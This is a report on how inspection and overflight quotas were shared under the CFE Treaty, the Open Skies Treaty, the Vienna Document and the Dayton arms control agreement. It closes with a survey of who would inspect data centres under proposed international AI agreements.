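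| Other state | Its flights over Russia and Belarus | Flights by Russia and Belarus over it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | 4 |
| France, Germany, United Kingdom (each) | 3 | 3 |
| Canada, Italy, Norway, Turkey (each) | 2 | 2 |
| Benelux, Denmark (each) | 1 | 2 |
| Poland | 1 | 0 |
| Greece | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 28 | 26 |

Seven of the pairs are equal. Benelux, Denmark and Greece each had one flight fewer than reciprocity allowed them. If all three had claimed the extra flight, the flights over Russia and Belarus would have reached 31. A state claiming a further flight would then have had to wait or displace another state's flight, so the right to equality depends on how many other states want to observe the same country.

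The first distribution also influenced later ones. Once the full quotas applied in 2006, members were to increase the original numbers in proportion where possible. The rise from 75 to 100 per cent, an increase of a third, would take the American share over Russia and Belarus from 8 flights to 10 or 11. Like the fallback rule, this gave an advantage to the states that had taken part in the 1992 negotiations.

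### Taking part without a bloc

Because groups are optional, a state can obtain and use a quota without belonging to an alliance. Hartwig Spitzer notes in a 2018 paper published by BITS, a research centre in Berlin, that members have the same rights and duties regardless of any alliance. Sweden and Finland, which then belonged to neither bloc, took an active part in the talks and later joined. A state applying to join can request a passive quota of a particular size, but the Commission decides by consensus, so any member can object. CFE, by contrast, made no provision for countries outside its two groups.

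Former allies could also observe one another without using up a bloc's common allowance. Twelve of the 89 flights in the first distribution were by one former Warsaw Pact member or successor state over another. Hungary and Romania each had a flight over the other, and Ukraine had one over each of four former allies.

NATO members nevertheless acted much like a bloc. They agreed informally not to fly over one another, and none of them asked for such a flight in the first distribution. This left most of their passive quotas unused. NATO's members could have received 108 flights under the 75 per cent limits but received 34. Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and the other eastern states could have received 57 and received 55. The United States had the same passive quota as Russia and Belarus but received only a seventh as many flights.

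Demand remained concentrated once the treaty was in use. Graef counts more than 1,500 flights from 2002 to 2020, almost a third of them over Russia and Belarus, close to their share of the first distribution. Raising every member's passive quota would therefore have done little for states that wanted to observe Russia, because the unused flights were mostly over countries that few others wanted to observe.

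States instead made room by sharing flights. The first distribution included two shared flights over Ukraine, one by the United States and Canada and one by Italy and Turkey. Without sharing, the requests would have required 11 flights, two more than Ukraine had to accept. *Open Skies in turbulence* counts 739 flights between August 2002 and the end of 2010, or nearly 90 a year, about 30 of them shared by two or three states. The German delegation credited sharing with giving every member all the observation quotas it had requested up to 2010. But partners on a shared flight have to agree on one route, so a government worried about a particular base may have to persuade the others to fly over it.

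## The Open Skies Treaty in use: shared images, disputes and withdrawals

Any member of the Open Skies Treaty can buy copies of the images from any flight, whether or not it took part. A country with a small quota and no observation aircraft can therefore study the same photographs as the state that made the flight. Under CFE, other governments normally saw only the inspection team's written report.

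### How one flight serves many states

Governments will rely on another country's pictures only if they know how it took them, so the treaty sets common resolution limits of 30 centimetres for cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared sensors and three metres for radar. Spitzer (2018), in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*, explains that the negotiators wanted observers to recognise a military vehicle but not to study details such as a tank's antenna. Cameras pick up finer detail at lower altitudes, so each aircraft has a minimum altitude for using them. Before an aircraft can enter service, any member can send experts to examine it, and every delegation that attends has to sign the certificate. In September 2018, only the US delegation declined to sign for two new Russian aircraft. Eight days later, Washington announced that it was ready to sign.

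Under the official treaty text published by the Government of Canada, the observing state must give the host and all other members at least 72 hours' notice. After arriving, its team submits a route at least 24 hours before take-off, and the host has four hours to accept it or propose changes. These notice periods give the host time to cover secret equipment, so the flights are better suited to watching missile sites, barracks and naval ports than troops on the move.

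The host can insist on supplying the aircraft, which officials call the taxi option. It then need not worry that a foreign aircraft might carry hidden sensors. In return, the host must normally fit the best sensors the treaty allows and carry the observers' representatives. If the observing state brings its own aircraft, the host can put two monitors and an interpreter on board, and usually another monitor at each sensor control station. Nobody may transmit images during the flight. Afterwards the crew seals the film in front of both sides, officials from both countries can watch technicians develop it, and the host receives a copy.

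Spitzer argues that this joint handling makes the images far harder to falsify than satellite pictures. If the United States showed an ally a satellite photograph of a Russian base, the ally would have to take it on trust, and Russia could call it a fake. Russia could hardly dismiss an Open Skies photograph that way, because its own officers were on board when it was taken.

Several states can also share a flight. A shared flight counts against the active quota of every observer, but only once against the host's passive quota (Arms Control Association, *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*, 2021). *Treaty on Open Skies: Could International Observation Flights be Canceled?* (Mariam Grigalashvili, 2018) uses a list of flights over Georgia that the country's defence ministry provided. The list shows 44 completed flights between 2003 and 2017, 37 of them shared. In 2007 Georgia received only four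 flights, but 13 countries took part in them.

Sharing also spread the cost of aircraft. In 2020 only nine members had certified aircraft. Nine countries, including Canada, France and Spain, formed a "Pod Group" that owned one set of cameras and moved it between their transport aircraft, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies* (2012). For 2002 to 2019, Graef counts 57 flights by European states and Canada on American aircraft, and 89 shared flights in which the United States used European aircraft.

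For every state to fly over every other once a year, each of the 34 members would have had to make 33 flights, for a total of 1,122. The members made about 100 a year. They managed with so few partly because they shared flights and images, and partly because many pairs of allies had no wish to observe each other.

The right to buy images is still weaker than the right to fly. The buyer cannot choose the route or the date, so a government worried about a particular base may find that nobody has photographed it recently. The buyer also has to tell the observed state which images it has requested, and this may reveal what it is worried about.

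### The flight record

The members made their 500th flight in August 2008, when a Benelux team flew over Bosnia and Herzegovina (OSCE's *500th flight marks milestone in Open Skies treaty*, 2008). They had passed 1,000 flights by September 2013, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies Hits Milestone*, and 1,500 by early October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). The last 500 took about six years, but the members made no quota flights in 2018, so they averaged about 100 a year in the other five.

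The most complete record of flights comes from Alexander Graef and Moritz Kütt, who obtained data from a NATO source on every flight from 2002 to 2019 and published their analysis in 2020. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *What the United States loses by quitting the Open Skies treaty* summarises their results. About 94 per cent of flights were over European states, including Russia. Russia and Belarus made less than 13 per cent of their flights over the United States and the rest over Europe and Canada.

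The United States made 112 flights on its own aircraft in those years, about half of them shared. Adding the 89 on European aircraft gives about 200, or roughly 12 for each year of flying. It never used as much as half of its quota of 42. Russia and Belarus, with the same quota, used all of theirs. Spitzer's figures for 2017 show the difference:

- Russia made 42 flights over NATO states, seven of them over the United States.
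- The United States made 16 flights over Russia and Belarus.
- Ukraine, with a quota of 12, made eight flights over western states and took part in three shared flights over Russia.

The original members had to accept a total of 225 flights a year, and the eight states that joined between 2002 and 2005 raised that total. A typical year had 100 flights, less than half of what the members had to accept.

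Sources differ on how much of the quota for Russia and Belarus states used. Spitzer writes that the two countries received 42 flights a year, the maximum. Graef's finding that they received almost a third of all flights implies an average of fewer than 30. Part of the gap may come from the early years, when the treaty capped flights at 75 per cent of each quota. Spitzer may also be counting shared flights once for each observer.

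Flights mattered most to countries near Russia that had no reconnaissance satellites, such as the Baltic states, Finland, Norway and Poland. After fighting began in eastern Ukraine in 2014, western states made about twenty flights along the Russian side of the border between April and July. The aircraft were unarmed, so they could not fly over the war zone. Russia offered flights over Crimea, which it had just annexed, but the other members refused because they did not recognise the annexation.

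### Kaliningrad and the Georgian border

The main disputes were about where flights could go, which the quotas did not settle. In April 2014 a Polish team flew a zigzag route over Kaliningrad, the small and heavily armed Russian region between Poland and Lithuania. Russia complained that the flight had disrupted the local airport and air traffic, and in June it limited flights over the region to 500 kilometres. It argued that observers could still see Kaliningrad properly and that the number of flights over Russia had not changed. The other members replied that the treaty did not allow this limit and that the limit reduced what they could see of an important military area.

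Russia allowed Estonia, Lithuania and the United States to fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad in February 2020. Graef could not tell whether this was a real concession or an attempt to influence the debate in Washington about leaving the treaty. He suggested that members could settle the dispute over Kaliningrad by agreeing special rules for regions cut off from a country's mainland.

The dispute over Georgia was harder to settle because it concerned borders. The treaty bars observation aircraft from flying within ten kilometres of the border of a non-member country. After its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. In May 2010 it used the ten-kilometre rule to reject a Romanian and American flight near Abkhazia. No other member agreed that the rule applied, since they all regarded both regions as part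 of Georgia, a treaty member.

Georgia responded in April 2012 by banning flights with Russian participation over its territory and giving up its own flights over Russia (Civil.ge's *Georgia Ceases Open Skies Treaty Vis-à-Vis Russia*, 2012). Grigalashvili considers this a lawful response to a Russian breach. Spitzer points out that the treaty obliges every member to accept flights and has no provision for suspending that duty towards one country. Both sides lost little in practice. Russia could buy other countries' images of Georgia, and Spitzer notes that foreign flights over Georgia had never covered the two regions.

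The United States also retaliated in September 2017, announcing a limit on the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and stopping Russian crews from staying overnight at two air bases. Davis reports in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that Russia responded by reducing the number of airfields open to American observation aircraft. In 2019 Russia refused to let a Canadian and American team fly over a military exercise. It cited flight safety and said that the United States had turned down another date.

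Russia also accused Britain and France of closing their overseas territories to flights, and Britain, Norway and Canada of setting minimum heights that kept Russian cameras from working at full capability. The Consultative Commission could discuss all these complaints, but any member could block a ruling against itself. Restricting the other side's flights was one of the few ways to apply pressure, and it left both sides with less information.

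### The year without flights

In October 2017, when the members were negotiating the next year's flights, Russia asked for a flight over Georgia. Georgia refused to approve any distribution of flights that included one, so the members made no quota flights from 1 January 2018. They had made about 100 in 2017. Crews kept in practice with training flights, many of them arranged bilaterally.

Russia had made the same request for 2016 but withdrew it, and the flights went ahead that year. In the spring of 2018 it offered to open the ten-kilometre strips if Georgia accepted Russian flights. Some members then criticised Georgia for refusing. Grigalashvili defends the refusal because, the day after Russia raised the matter in the Commission in April, the Russian foreign ministry published a document that still described the two regions as independent states and justified the restriction. If Georgia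 had accepted, it would have lost its leverage without any assurance that Russia had changed its position.

When members cannot agree on new flights over a country, the treaty's fallback rule keeps the previous year's flights. This rule should have limited the dispute's effect on other countries. Georgia received three flights in 2017, none with Russian participation, so repeating that distribution would have kept Russia from flying over Georgia for another year while flights over every other country went ahead.

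The most likely explanation for the fallback rule's failure is that the members approved all the flights together. This is partly inference, because the Commission meets in private and neither Spitzer nor Grigalashvili mentions the rule. Grigalashvili does write that the members had to agree on the whole document and could not approve each state's flights separately. The Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Decision No. 14/04/rev.1 To The Treaty On Open Skies* (2004), which set the flights for 2005, is one such package. It gave Germany three flights over Russia and Belarus, one of them shared with France and another with Spain and Latvia, and also listed flights over other countries.

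The fallback rule covers a disagreement about one country, but Georgia was withholding its consent from a document that covered every country. The members could have adopted the undisputed parts separately, but that would have required consensus, and Russia had little reason to help the others fly while its own request went unmet. A state could also have claimed its 2017 flights under the rule without a new decision, but nobody had the authority to overrule a host that turned the aircraft away.

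An earlier dispute did less harm. From January 2011, Greece and Turkey blocked the Commission's regular decision-making sessions by quarrelling over whether Cyprus's application to join should stay on the agenda. *Open Skies in turbulence* reports that the members still agreed in October 2011 on the flights for 2012. They could set the quarrel aside for that decision because it did not concern any of the flights, whereas Georgia objected to part of the flight plan itself.

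The stoppage hurt some members more than others. Bob Corker, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, said the United States could do without the data but that 32 other countries did not have the alternatives it had (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*, 2018). The United States did fly over Ukraine on 6 December 2018, but NTI classes this as an extraordinary flight, outside the quotas.

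On 22 October 2018, members agreed on the flights for 2019, after Russia decided not to ask for one over Georgia. The Russian foreign ministry still blamed the loss of the 2018 flights on Georgia and its "protectors" (Interfax's *Distribution of quotas for 2019 observation flights does not remove problem*, 2018). The compromise did not settle the dispute. In April 2019 Russia again refused to let a joint Swedish, German and American flight enter the ten-kilometre strips, according to a Russian statement carried by the Georgian broadcaster Rustavi 2.

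### The American withdrawal

On 21 May 2020 the United States announced that it would leave the treaty in six months. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cited Russian violations and said the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. The State Department had criticised Russia's conduct for years but did not formally find Russia in violation until 2018. Republican critics in the Senate had also called the treaty's benefits marginal, because American satellites could take better pictures, and had objected to paying to replace two aircraft built in the 1960s.

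The Georgian newspaper The Messenger reported that Russia denied violating the treaty and called the American conditions an ultimatum. Ten NATO members, along with Finland and Sweden, said they shared the concerns about Russia but regretted the American decision and would continue to carry out the treaty. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, blamed Russia's restrictions for undermining the treaty, and Georgia supported the United States.

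Most members agreed that Russia was breaking the rules, but Davis notes that none besides the United States thought the breaches serious enough to endanger the treaty. Russia was restricting flights over Kaliningrad and two narrow border strips, but observers could still photograph most of the country. Before the announcement, 16 retired European commanders and defence ministers had warned that leaving would put the United States at a disadvantage, because it could no longer fly over Russia while Russia could still photograph American forces in Europe. The withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020.

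### The Russian withdrawal

The US withdrawal made members' right to obtain each other's images a problem for Russia. In April 2020 Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative in Vienna, had predicted that NATO members would pass pictures of Russia to the United States, while Russia could no longer fly over US territory. The United States had for years acquired copies of other members' images of Russia and Belarus. It lost the right to them when it left the treaty, because members may share the data only with one another.

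Russia wanted the remaining members to confirm this in a legally binding form and to promise not to close any part of their territory to Russian flights because of American bases there. *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* (Graef) describes how the talks broke down. On 11 December 2020, Russia submitted a draft decision to the Commission, which was due to discuss it on 25 January. On 22 December, Russia sent the other governments a diplomatic note saying it would begin to withdraw unless they accepted the draft before 1 January. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum on 30 December but offered to keep talking in the Commission.

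Both demands largely restated existing duties, so the Europeans could have met much of their substance while conceding little. However, a promise not to share images would have been almost impossible to check. Film had to go through a laboratory with both sides present, but a government can copy a digital file without leaving much trace. Graef nonetheless suggested in 2020 that members publicly make such a promise. He thought Russia cared more about its standing relative to the United States than about military secrets, since American satellites could already take pictures at least as good as those from Open Skies flights.

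Russia announced on 15 January 2021 that it would begin to withdraw, but said it might stop if the United States returned. As a candidate, Joe Biden had condemned the American withdrawal, but his administration told allies that rejoining a treaty Russia was violating would send the "wrong message". A new ratification would also have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. On 27 May the administration told Russia that the United States would not return. Vladimir Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June, and Russia left on 18 December 2021.

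### The treaty without Russia and the United States

The remaining members immediately had trouble with the quotas. In October 2021 some of them applied to fly over Russia in 2022, although Russia was about to leave the treaty, and Russia refused. At the end of 2021 the members still had not agreed how to distribute the quotas for 2022. Russia had dissolved its group with Belarus in June. Belarus had no observation aircraft of its own and planned neither to make nor to receive flights in 2022.

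The OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* lists 32 members and says the Commission still meets monthly and reviews the quotas each year. Finland and Sweden have joined NATO, so 28 of the 32 now belong to the alliance. If NATO members still follow their understanding not to fly over one another, they can use their quotas only over Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine, and the war rules out flights over much of Ukraine. In his account of the Russian withdrawal, Graef warned that some governments might no longer find the flights worth their cost.

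Flights nevertheless continued in 2025. In July a team led by Portugal, with officers from Spain, the Benelux countries and Romania, flew 711.5 kilometres over Bosnia and Herzegovina in a Romanian aircraft. According to the Spanish Defence Staff's *The Spanish Verification Unit Participates in an 'Open Skies' Observation Flight* (2025), the team took 600 images, mainly of military installations, and every participating country received a copy. Bosnia's defence ministry announced another flight by France, Germany, Croatia, Hungary and the Czech Republic for the following week (FENA's *Observation flight over BiH under 'Open Skies' Treaty scheduled for July 21–25*, 2025). Members were then operating three aircraft. The Romanian and German ones carried digital cameras, and the Turkish one still used film.

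## Inspection quotas without blocs: the Vienna Document and the Dayton arms control agreement

Under CFE and Open Skies, governments agreed in advance who would inspect whom. Two other European agreements of the 1990s worked without blocs. The Vienna Document has 57 participating states and grants inspections to whichever governments ask first. The arms control agreement that followed the Dayton peace accords began with five parties, all from the former Yugoslavia, and relied heavily on outside help.

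### Three inspections a year

The Vienna Document is a set of measures meant to make military activity in Europe and Central Asia more predictable. The members of the CSCE, now the OSCE, adopted it in 1990 and issued the current version in 2011. It is a political commitment, not a treaty, and sets no ceilings on weapons. *The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov, 2019) summarises the main duties. Each state reports its forces and major weapons every year and gives 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks. If an exercise involves 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, the state must also invite observers.

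Other governments can check these reports in two ways:

- **Inspections.** A team of up to four people spends up to 48 hours in an area that the inspecting state has specified. Every state must accept three inspections a year, but only one from the same country.
- **Evaluation visits.** A team checks what a state has reported about a particular unit. A state must accept one visit a year for every 60 units it reports, with a minimum of one and a maximum of 15.

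*Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe* (Lachowski, 2004) traces the quota of three inspections to a 1986 agreement and the formula for evaluation visits to 1990. The 2011 Vienna Document kept both quotas, although the number of participating states had grown from 35 to 56 since 1986.

The Vienna Document has passive quotas but no active ones. Its inspection quota does not depend on the size of a country's army. Russia and Luxembourg must each accept three inspections a year, whereas the long-run CFE rules would have required the Soviet Union to accept 136 and Luxembourg one. With 57 states, the total cannot exceed 171 inspections a year, and the other 56 states can compete for the three inspections in any one country.

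### The rush at the start of the year

Since 1999, governments have had to request an inspection no more than five days before their team enters the country, so they cannot reserve one for later in the year. A government that waits until it is worried may find that three others have already used up the quota. The safest time to inspect is therefore early in the year. Lachowski reports that visits were concentrated in the first quarter and quickly exhausted the quotas, and that the problem persisted despite attempts to solve it.

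A change of wording in 1994 may have added to the rush. The 1992 text allowed a state to request an inspection where compliance was "in doubt", but the 1994 version dropped this phrase. Governments no longer had to express suspicion, and inspections became routine.

The shortage must have affected only some countries. Wallner counts 12 inspections in 1993, 20 in 1994 and 23 in 1995, when the participating states together had to accept more than 150 a year. They also carried out 60 evaluation visits in 1995. As under CFE, Western governments were the main users, because poorer states could not afford the work. The online encyclopaedia article *Vienna Document* gives averages of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year from 1992 to 2012. If those averages are right, inspections became far more common after 1995 but still used little more than half the total quota.

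To spread out evaluation visits, governments agreed that from 1999 no state had to accept more than two in a month. A quota of 15 would therefore take at least eight months to use up, but a country with a quota of two could still receive both visits in January. The limit did not apply to inspections. The 1999 text also allowed teams to include up to three nationalities, so that one inspection could serve three governments.

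Lachowski lists several proposals from the same period that would have gone further: larger quotas, a fairer distribution among states and over the year, and a right to turn unused inspections into evaluation visits. Some governments wanted an OSCE body to coordinate the quotas, or suggested planning visits a year ahead, as CFE members did. An OSCE arms control agency was a popular idea in the mid-1990s, but governments dropped it. In 2009 Norway was still asking for more evaluation visits, according to a leaked American diplomatic cable published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site.

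### Ukraine in 2014

On 26 February 2014, as the crisis over Crimea began, Russia announced an exercise with 38,000 soldiers. *Military Confidence-Building and Conventional Arms Control in Europe* (Lüdeking, 2015) explains that Russia did not have to give the usual 42 days' notice because it had not told the troops in advance. Russia also invited no observers, because it had divided the exercise into parts that each fell below the threshold for inviting them.

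Inspections were the main way left to see what was happening. Switzerland, Lithuania and Ukraine each made one in March 2014 and found no violations. Together these used up Russia's quota for the year, and Russia refused to accept any more voluntarily. Interfax's *Defense Ministry* (2014) quotes a Russian official, Sergei Ryzhkov, confirming on 19 March that the coming Ukrainian inspection would be the last that year. Fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine the following month, and no government had a right to another inspection in Russia until January.

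Schmidt, in *The Link between Conventional Arms Control and Crisis Management*, puts Russia's quota for evaluation visits at only two a year, which brought the total for inspections and evaluation visits to five. An OSCE count cited by Shakirov shows exactly five verification activities in Russia by the end of October 2014, shared among 11 states. Schmidt estimates that the adapted CFE Treaty, had it entered into force, would have allowed another 30 inspections a year on Russian territory.

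Ukraine, by contrast, invited more visits than it had to accept, and the visiting states paid for them. By June 2015, 26 countries had taken part in 25 verification activities there, according to the OSCE (2015). Ukraine had also invited a larger group under the document's rules on reducing risks, and 30 states sent 56 people in March 2014, but armed men stopped them from entering Crimea. On 25 April, separatists in Sloviansk seized a German-led inspection team and held it until 3 May. Schmidt writes that regular inspections in the separatist areas soon ended.

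The number of inspections was only part of the problem, because even without a quota, inspectors would have needed the cooperation of whoever held the territory. Ukraine could waive its quota but could not give inspectors access to places it did not control, and Russia could refuse extra visits to the places Russia controlled. But a larger quota, or one that lasted longer, would have let other governments keep watching Russian forces near the border after March.

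Spreading three inspections over the year would also have had a drawback. If Russia had had to accept one inspection in each four-month period, two would have remained after April, but only one government could have inspected the February exercise. With so small a quota, states had to choose between inspecting closely at the start of a crisis and being able to inspect later.

### Failed reform and the end of inspections in Russia

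Lüdeking proposed higher quotas, compulsory acceptance of requests for verification in a crisis, and a mechanism that a neutral party such as the OSCE Secretariat could use. These changes needed the consent of every participating state. In November 2016 Western governments tried to issue a new version of the Vienna Document, but Russia refused, arguing that it could not be updated separately from NATO's policy towards Russia and the wider problem of conventional arms control. Shakirov reports that NATO wanted the changes because relations were poor and it wanted Russian military activity to be easier to see.

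The existing Vienna Document nevertheless stayed in use. Shakirov noted in 2019 that no state had suspended it, although Russia had suspended CFE, and that inspections had continued in 2018, when Open Skies members made no quota flights. Governments had blocked the yearly distribution of active quotas in Open Skies. The Vienna Document has no active quotas to distribute, which probably helped keep it in use.

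That protected inspections from a dispute over procedure, but a host could still stop accepting them. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia announced in early 2022, before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, that it would no longer host inspections or evaluation visits, citing the COVID-19 pandemic. The Vienna Document excuses a state from an inspection in cases of *force majeure*, meaning events beyond its control, but Lachowski found in 2004 that governments had still not agreed on a definition. EU and NATO policy now excludes such inspections too, and Graef argues that the relevance of these instruments depends on ending the war.

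### Former enemies in the Balkans

The Dayton peace accords ended the war in Bosnia in 1995. Article IV of their Annex 1-B called for talks on limiting weapons, which led to an agreement signed in Florence on 14 June 1996. Its five parties, most of which had been at war a year earlier, were Croatia, the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro), Bosnia and Herzegovina, and the two entities within Bosnia (the Federation and Republika Srpska).

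The agreement borrowed its main provisions from CFE. It limited the same five kinds of weapon, and the parties exchanged data on their forces each year and inspected one another to check it. Each had a quota of inspections to accept. The parties later reduced the quotas, along with the number of sites and units open to inspection. The Croatian Ministry of Foreign and European Affairs' *The Agreement on Sub-Regional Arms Control* gives totals for the first 25 years:

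| Activity | Total |
|---|---|
| Weapons destroyed | 10,292 |
| Inspection missions | 476 |
| Inspections | 776 |
| Inspections of weapons reductions | 129 |
| Outside assistants who took part | almost 1,300 |
| Guest observers | 140 |

The number of weapons is higher than the 6,580 that Simonet gives, probably because his figure covers only the initial cuts.

The 776 inspections average about 31 a year. Five parties need 20 inspections for each to inspect every other once, and four parties need 12. There were therefore enough for each party to visit every other at least once a year, which was impossible in CFE, Open Skies or the Vienna Document. With so few members, the parties had much less need for a system for dividing inspections among themselves.

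The number of inspections per mission also fell. The parties had averaged two per mission by the time of the OSCE's *300th mission and 600th inspection under the Dayton Agreement*. Over the next 176 missions, they made 176 inspections, an average of one per mission. Smaller armies and lower quotas probably left less to inspect on each trip.

### The OSCE's part and the handover

The Balkan governments had outside help when they began inspecting one another. The peace accords required the OSCE to help them negotiate the agreement, carry it out and verify it, including by checking what they declared. In December 1995, OSCE members decided to appoint a Personal Representative of the Chairperson-in-Office, the foreign minister who leads the organisation for a year. The representative's staff included a data analyst and an operations officer, two posts held by Konstanty and Schreiber, who wrote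 *Florence Agreement lives up to arms-control promise*.

Twenty-nine other OSCE states supplied assistants and guest observers for the inspections, with an average of nearly three assistants per mission. Like the guests on NATO's CFE teams, these outsiders would have made reports harder to dismiss, and they would also have discouraged inspectors from exaggerating. The parties still inspected one another, rather than handing inspections over to the OSCE, and they reviewed the results in their own body, the Sub-Regional Consultative Commission, and at a conference every two years.

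Outside help became less necessary as the parties gained experience. By July 2009 their foreign ministries were ready to take on more of the work, according to the OSCE's *Parties to the Dayton Peace Accords ready to take more responsibility* (2009). By then there were four parties, because Bosnia took part as a single state and Montenegro had separated from Serbia. In September 2011 the Personal Representative, the Italian general Costanzo Periotto, told the OSCE that the parties were ready to take over from the international community. They amended the agreement and had assumed full responsibility by about 2014.

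Inspections continued after the handover. The Croatian ministry reports that 2020 was the first year without any, because of the pandemic, and that the parties held video meetings instead.

Schmidt calls this agreement the only exception to the poor record of European arms control in crises. He also points out that outside powers imposed it, so it does not show that governments emerging from a war would accept such inspections by choice. The parties also had reason to cooperate because they wanted closer ties with the EU and NATO, and Konstanty and Schreiber describe good relations between neighbours as essential for this. Russia faced no comparable pressure to keep accepting inspections under CFE or the Vienna Document.

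### What the division of inspections added

The four agreements differ in who chose the inspecting states, how much outside help they used and how they fared when relations worsened.

| Agreement | Who decides which state inspects | Outside help | When relations worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFE | Each group divides the inspections among its members | No international staff; NATO coordinated its own members | Russia stopped taking part in 2007, and the others continued |
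| Open Skies | All members agree on a distribution each year | No international inspectors | A dispute between two members stopped quota flights for 2018 |
| Vienna Document | The first states to ask | No standing inspectors; OSCE staff joined a special visit in 2014 | Russia's quota ran out in March 2014, and it stopped hosting visits in 2022 |
| Dayton Article IV | The parties, who are few enough to visit one another regularly | An OSCE representative and almost 1,300 assistants | Inspections took place every year until 2020, but the parties did not return to war with one another |

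Dividing inspections by group let NATO members leave some visits for later in the year, knowing that no other country outside the eastern group could take them. They could not do this under the Vienna Document, even if all of them agreed to wait, because states outside NATO could use up the quota. Of the three states that used Russia's quota in March 2014, only Lithuania belonged to NATO. The others were Switzerland, which was neutral, and Ukraine, which had the most urgent reason to inspect.

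States can coordinate to some extent without formally dividing the quota. Schmidt describes how Russia and Belarus combined their CFE and Vienna Document inspections in 1999 to check NATO's preparations for the Kosovo war. But two governments can agree on a plan far more easily than 57 can, and other states can still use the quota first.

The Vienna Document gave neutral states an equal chance to inspect, as Open Skies did and CFE did not. A larger quota would have reduced the need to divide inspections in advance. When a country has to accept only three inspections, even a fair division leaves at least 53 of the other 56 states without one.

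## Who would inspect under current proposals for AI agreements

A trained officer can recognise a tank on sight, but an inspector looking at the racks of specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models in data centres would learn little about what the chips were computing. Most research on verifying AI agreements therefore deals with how to check a computation. Fewer writers have proposed who should do the checking, and they disagree about whether it should be governments or an international agency.

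### Studies that leave the choice open

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues look for ways a government could prove that its data centres follow agreed rules without giving away secrets. In their main scheme, a state runs its AI on hardware that both it and the verifying state have examined. The hardware produces cryptographic commitments, which reveal nothing about a computation but would later show if anyone had altered the record of it. The state then brings its records to a second data centre on neutral ground. Software there tests them against the rules, and both sides learn only the result. Human inspectors would still have to examine the hardware at the start and watch technicians replace parts. Harack and colleagues think such a system could work within a few years if governments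 made a serious effort.

Under current proposals, a state or an international body could inspect another state's data centres directly. Alternatively, an international body could check only that national regulators were applying the agreed rules, as in civil aviation. A third option is for states to send groups of experts to inspect one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do to check each other's controls on money laundering. Peer inspection among many states is therefore also used outside European arms control.

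Harack and colleagues take no position on which arrangement is best, or on whether AI agreements need an international institution. They expect verifying states to prefer direct checks, which give more reliable information, and inspected states to prefer indirect ones, which protect secrets. They think an institution is most useful when three or more states must run complicated procedures together. They do not tie their scheme to a particular set of members. A state could use the same equipment to show that it was keeping global, regional and national rules, so it might not need a new installation whenever another government joined. But each new member would have to confirm for itself that the hardware was sound.

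Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, cover AI work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. A verifier would need to establish four things:

- The state's declared models and their outputs came about as it claims.
- Those models pass the required tests.
- The state has accounted for all the computing in its known data centres.
- It has no hidden data centres.

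They propose six largely independent ways of checking compliance: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They deliberately do not say which organisations should carry out the checks. The verifier in their model could be a government or a third party, and a new member would simply be another state to check.

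The proposed verification methods do not all suit the same inspector. A government can gather intelligence by itself, but other countries may struggle to confirm its findings. Both countries must trust a device that one attaches to the other's chips, and in a large agreement many governments would have to examine its design.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) mainly covers how the United States and China could check on each other. It considers how to locate AI chips, confirm that known chips are not training a very large model, and make sure that a safety test was run on the right model. The simplest method, which governments could use immediately, is for "international inspectors" to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. The phrase could mean officials of the two governments or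 the staff of a new agency.

Scher and Thiergart would rather limit the number of essential members than find a way to include many. If export controls kept advanced chips in a few countries, fewer governments would have to take part. Five such countries would form only ten pairs, few enough for each country to inspect all the others. But countries without large data centres might also want to inspect, and would have little to open to inspection in return. Scher and Thiergart also warn that developers may learn to train one model across many smaller sites, perhaps with 5,000 chips each, which would increase the number of places to watch.

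### An agency that checks national regulators

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. National regulators would do most of the oversight. Companies would notify them before large training runs, report how they used their data centres and submit models for testing before release. The agency would check that each country's regulation met a common standard.

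Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wants the agency to develop in five phases. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, which began among the United States and its allies. Its members would first test models together, then agree on safeguards and monitor whether countries followed them. The agency would try out audits and inspections of data centres only in the last phase. It could concentrate on five to ten companies, because few others can afford to train the largest models.

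Other countries would join to get chips. Under a companion treaty, states without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that this ban would be easier to enforce than controls on nuclear supplies. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many of the steps in making AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies.

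CFE and Open Skies offered no comparable reward for joining. But a threat to withhold chips works best against countries that import them. It would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most AI chips, and the pressure on China would weaken as its own chip industry grows. An agreement would need these two countries more than any others, so they would need other reasons to join.

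### Inspection led by the United States and China

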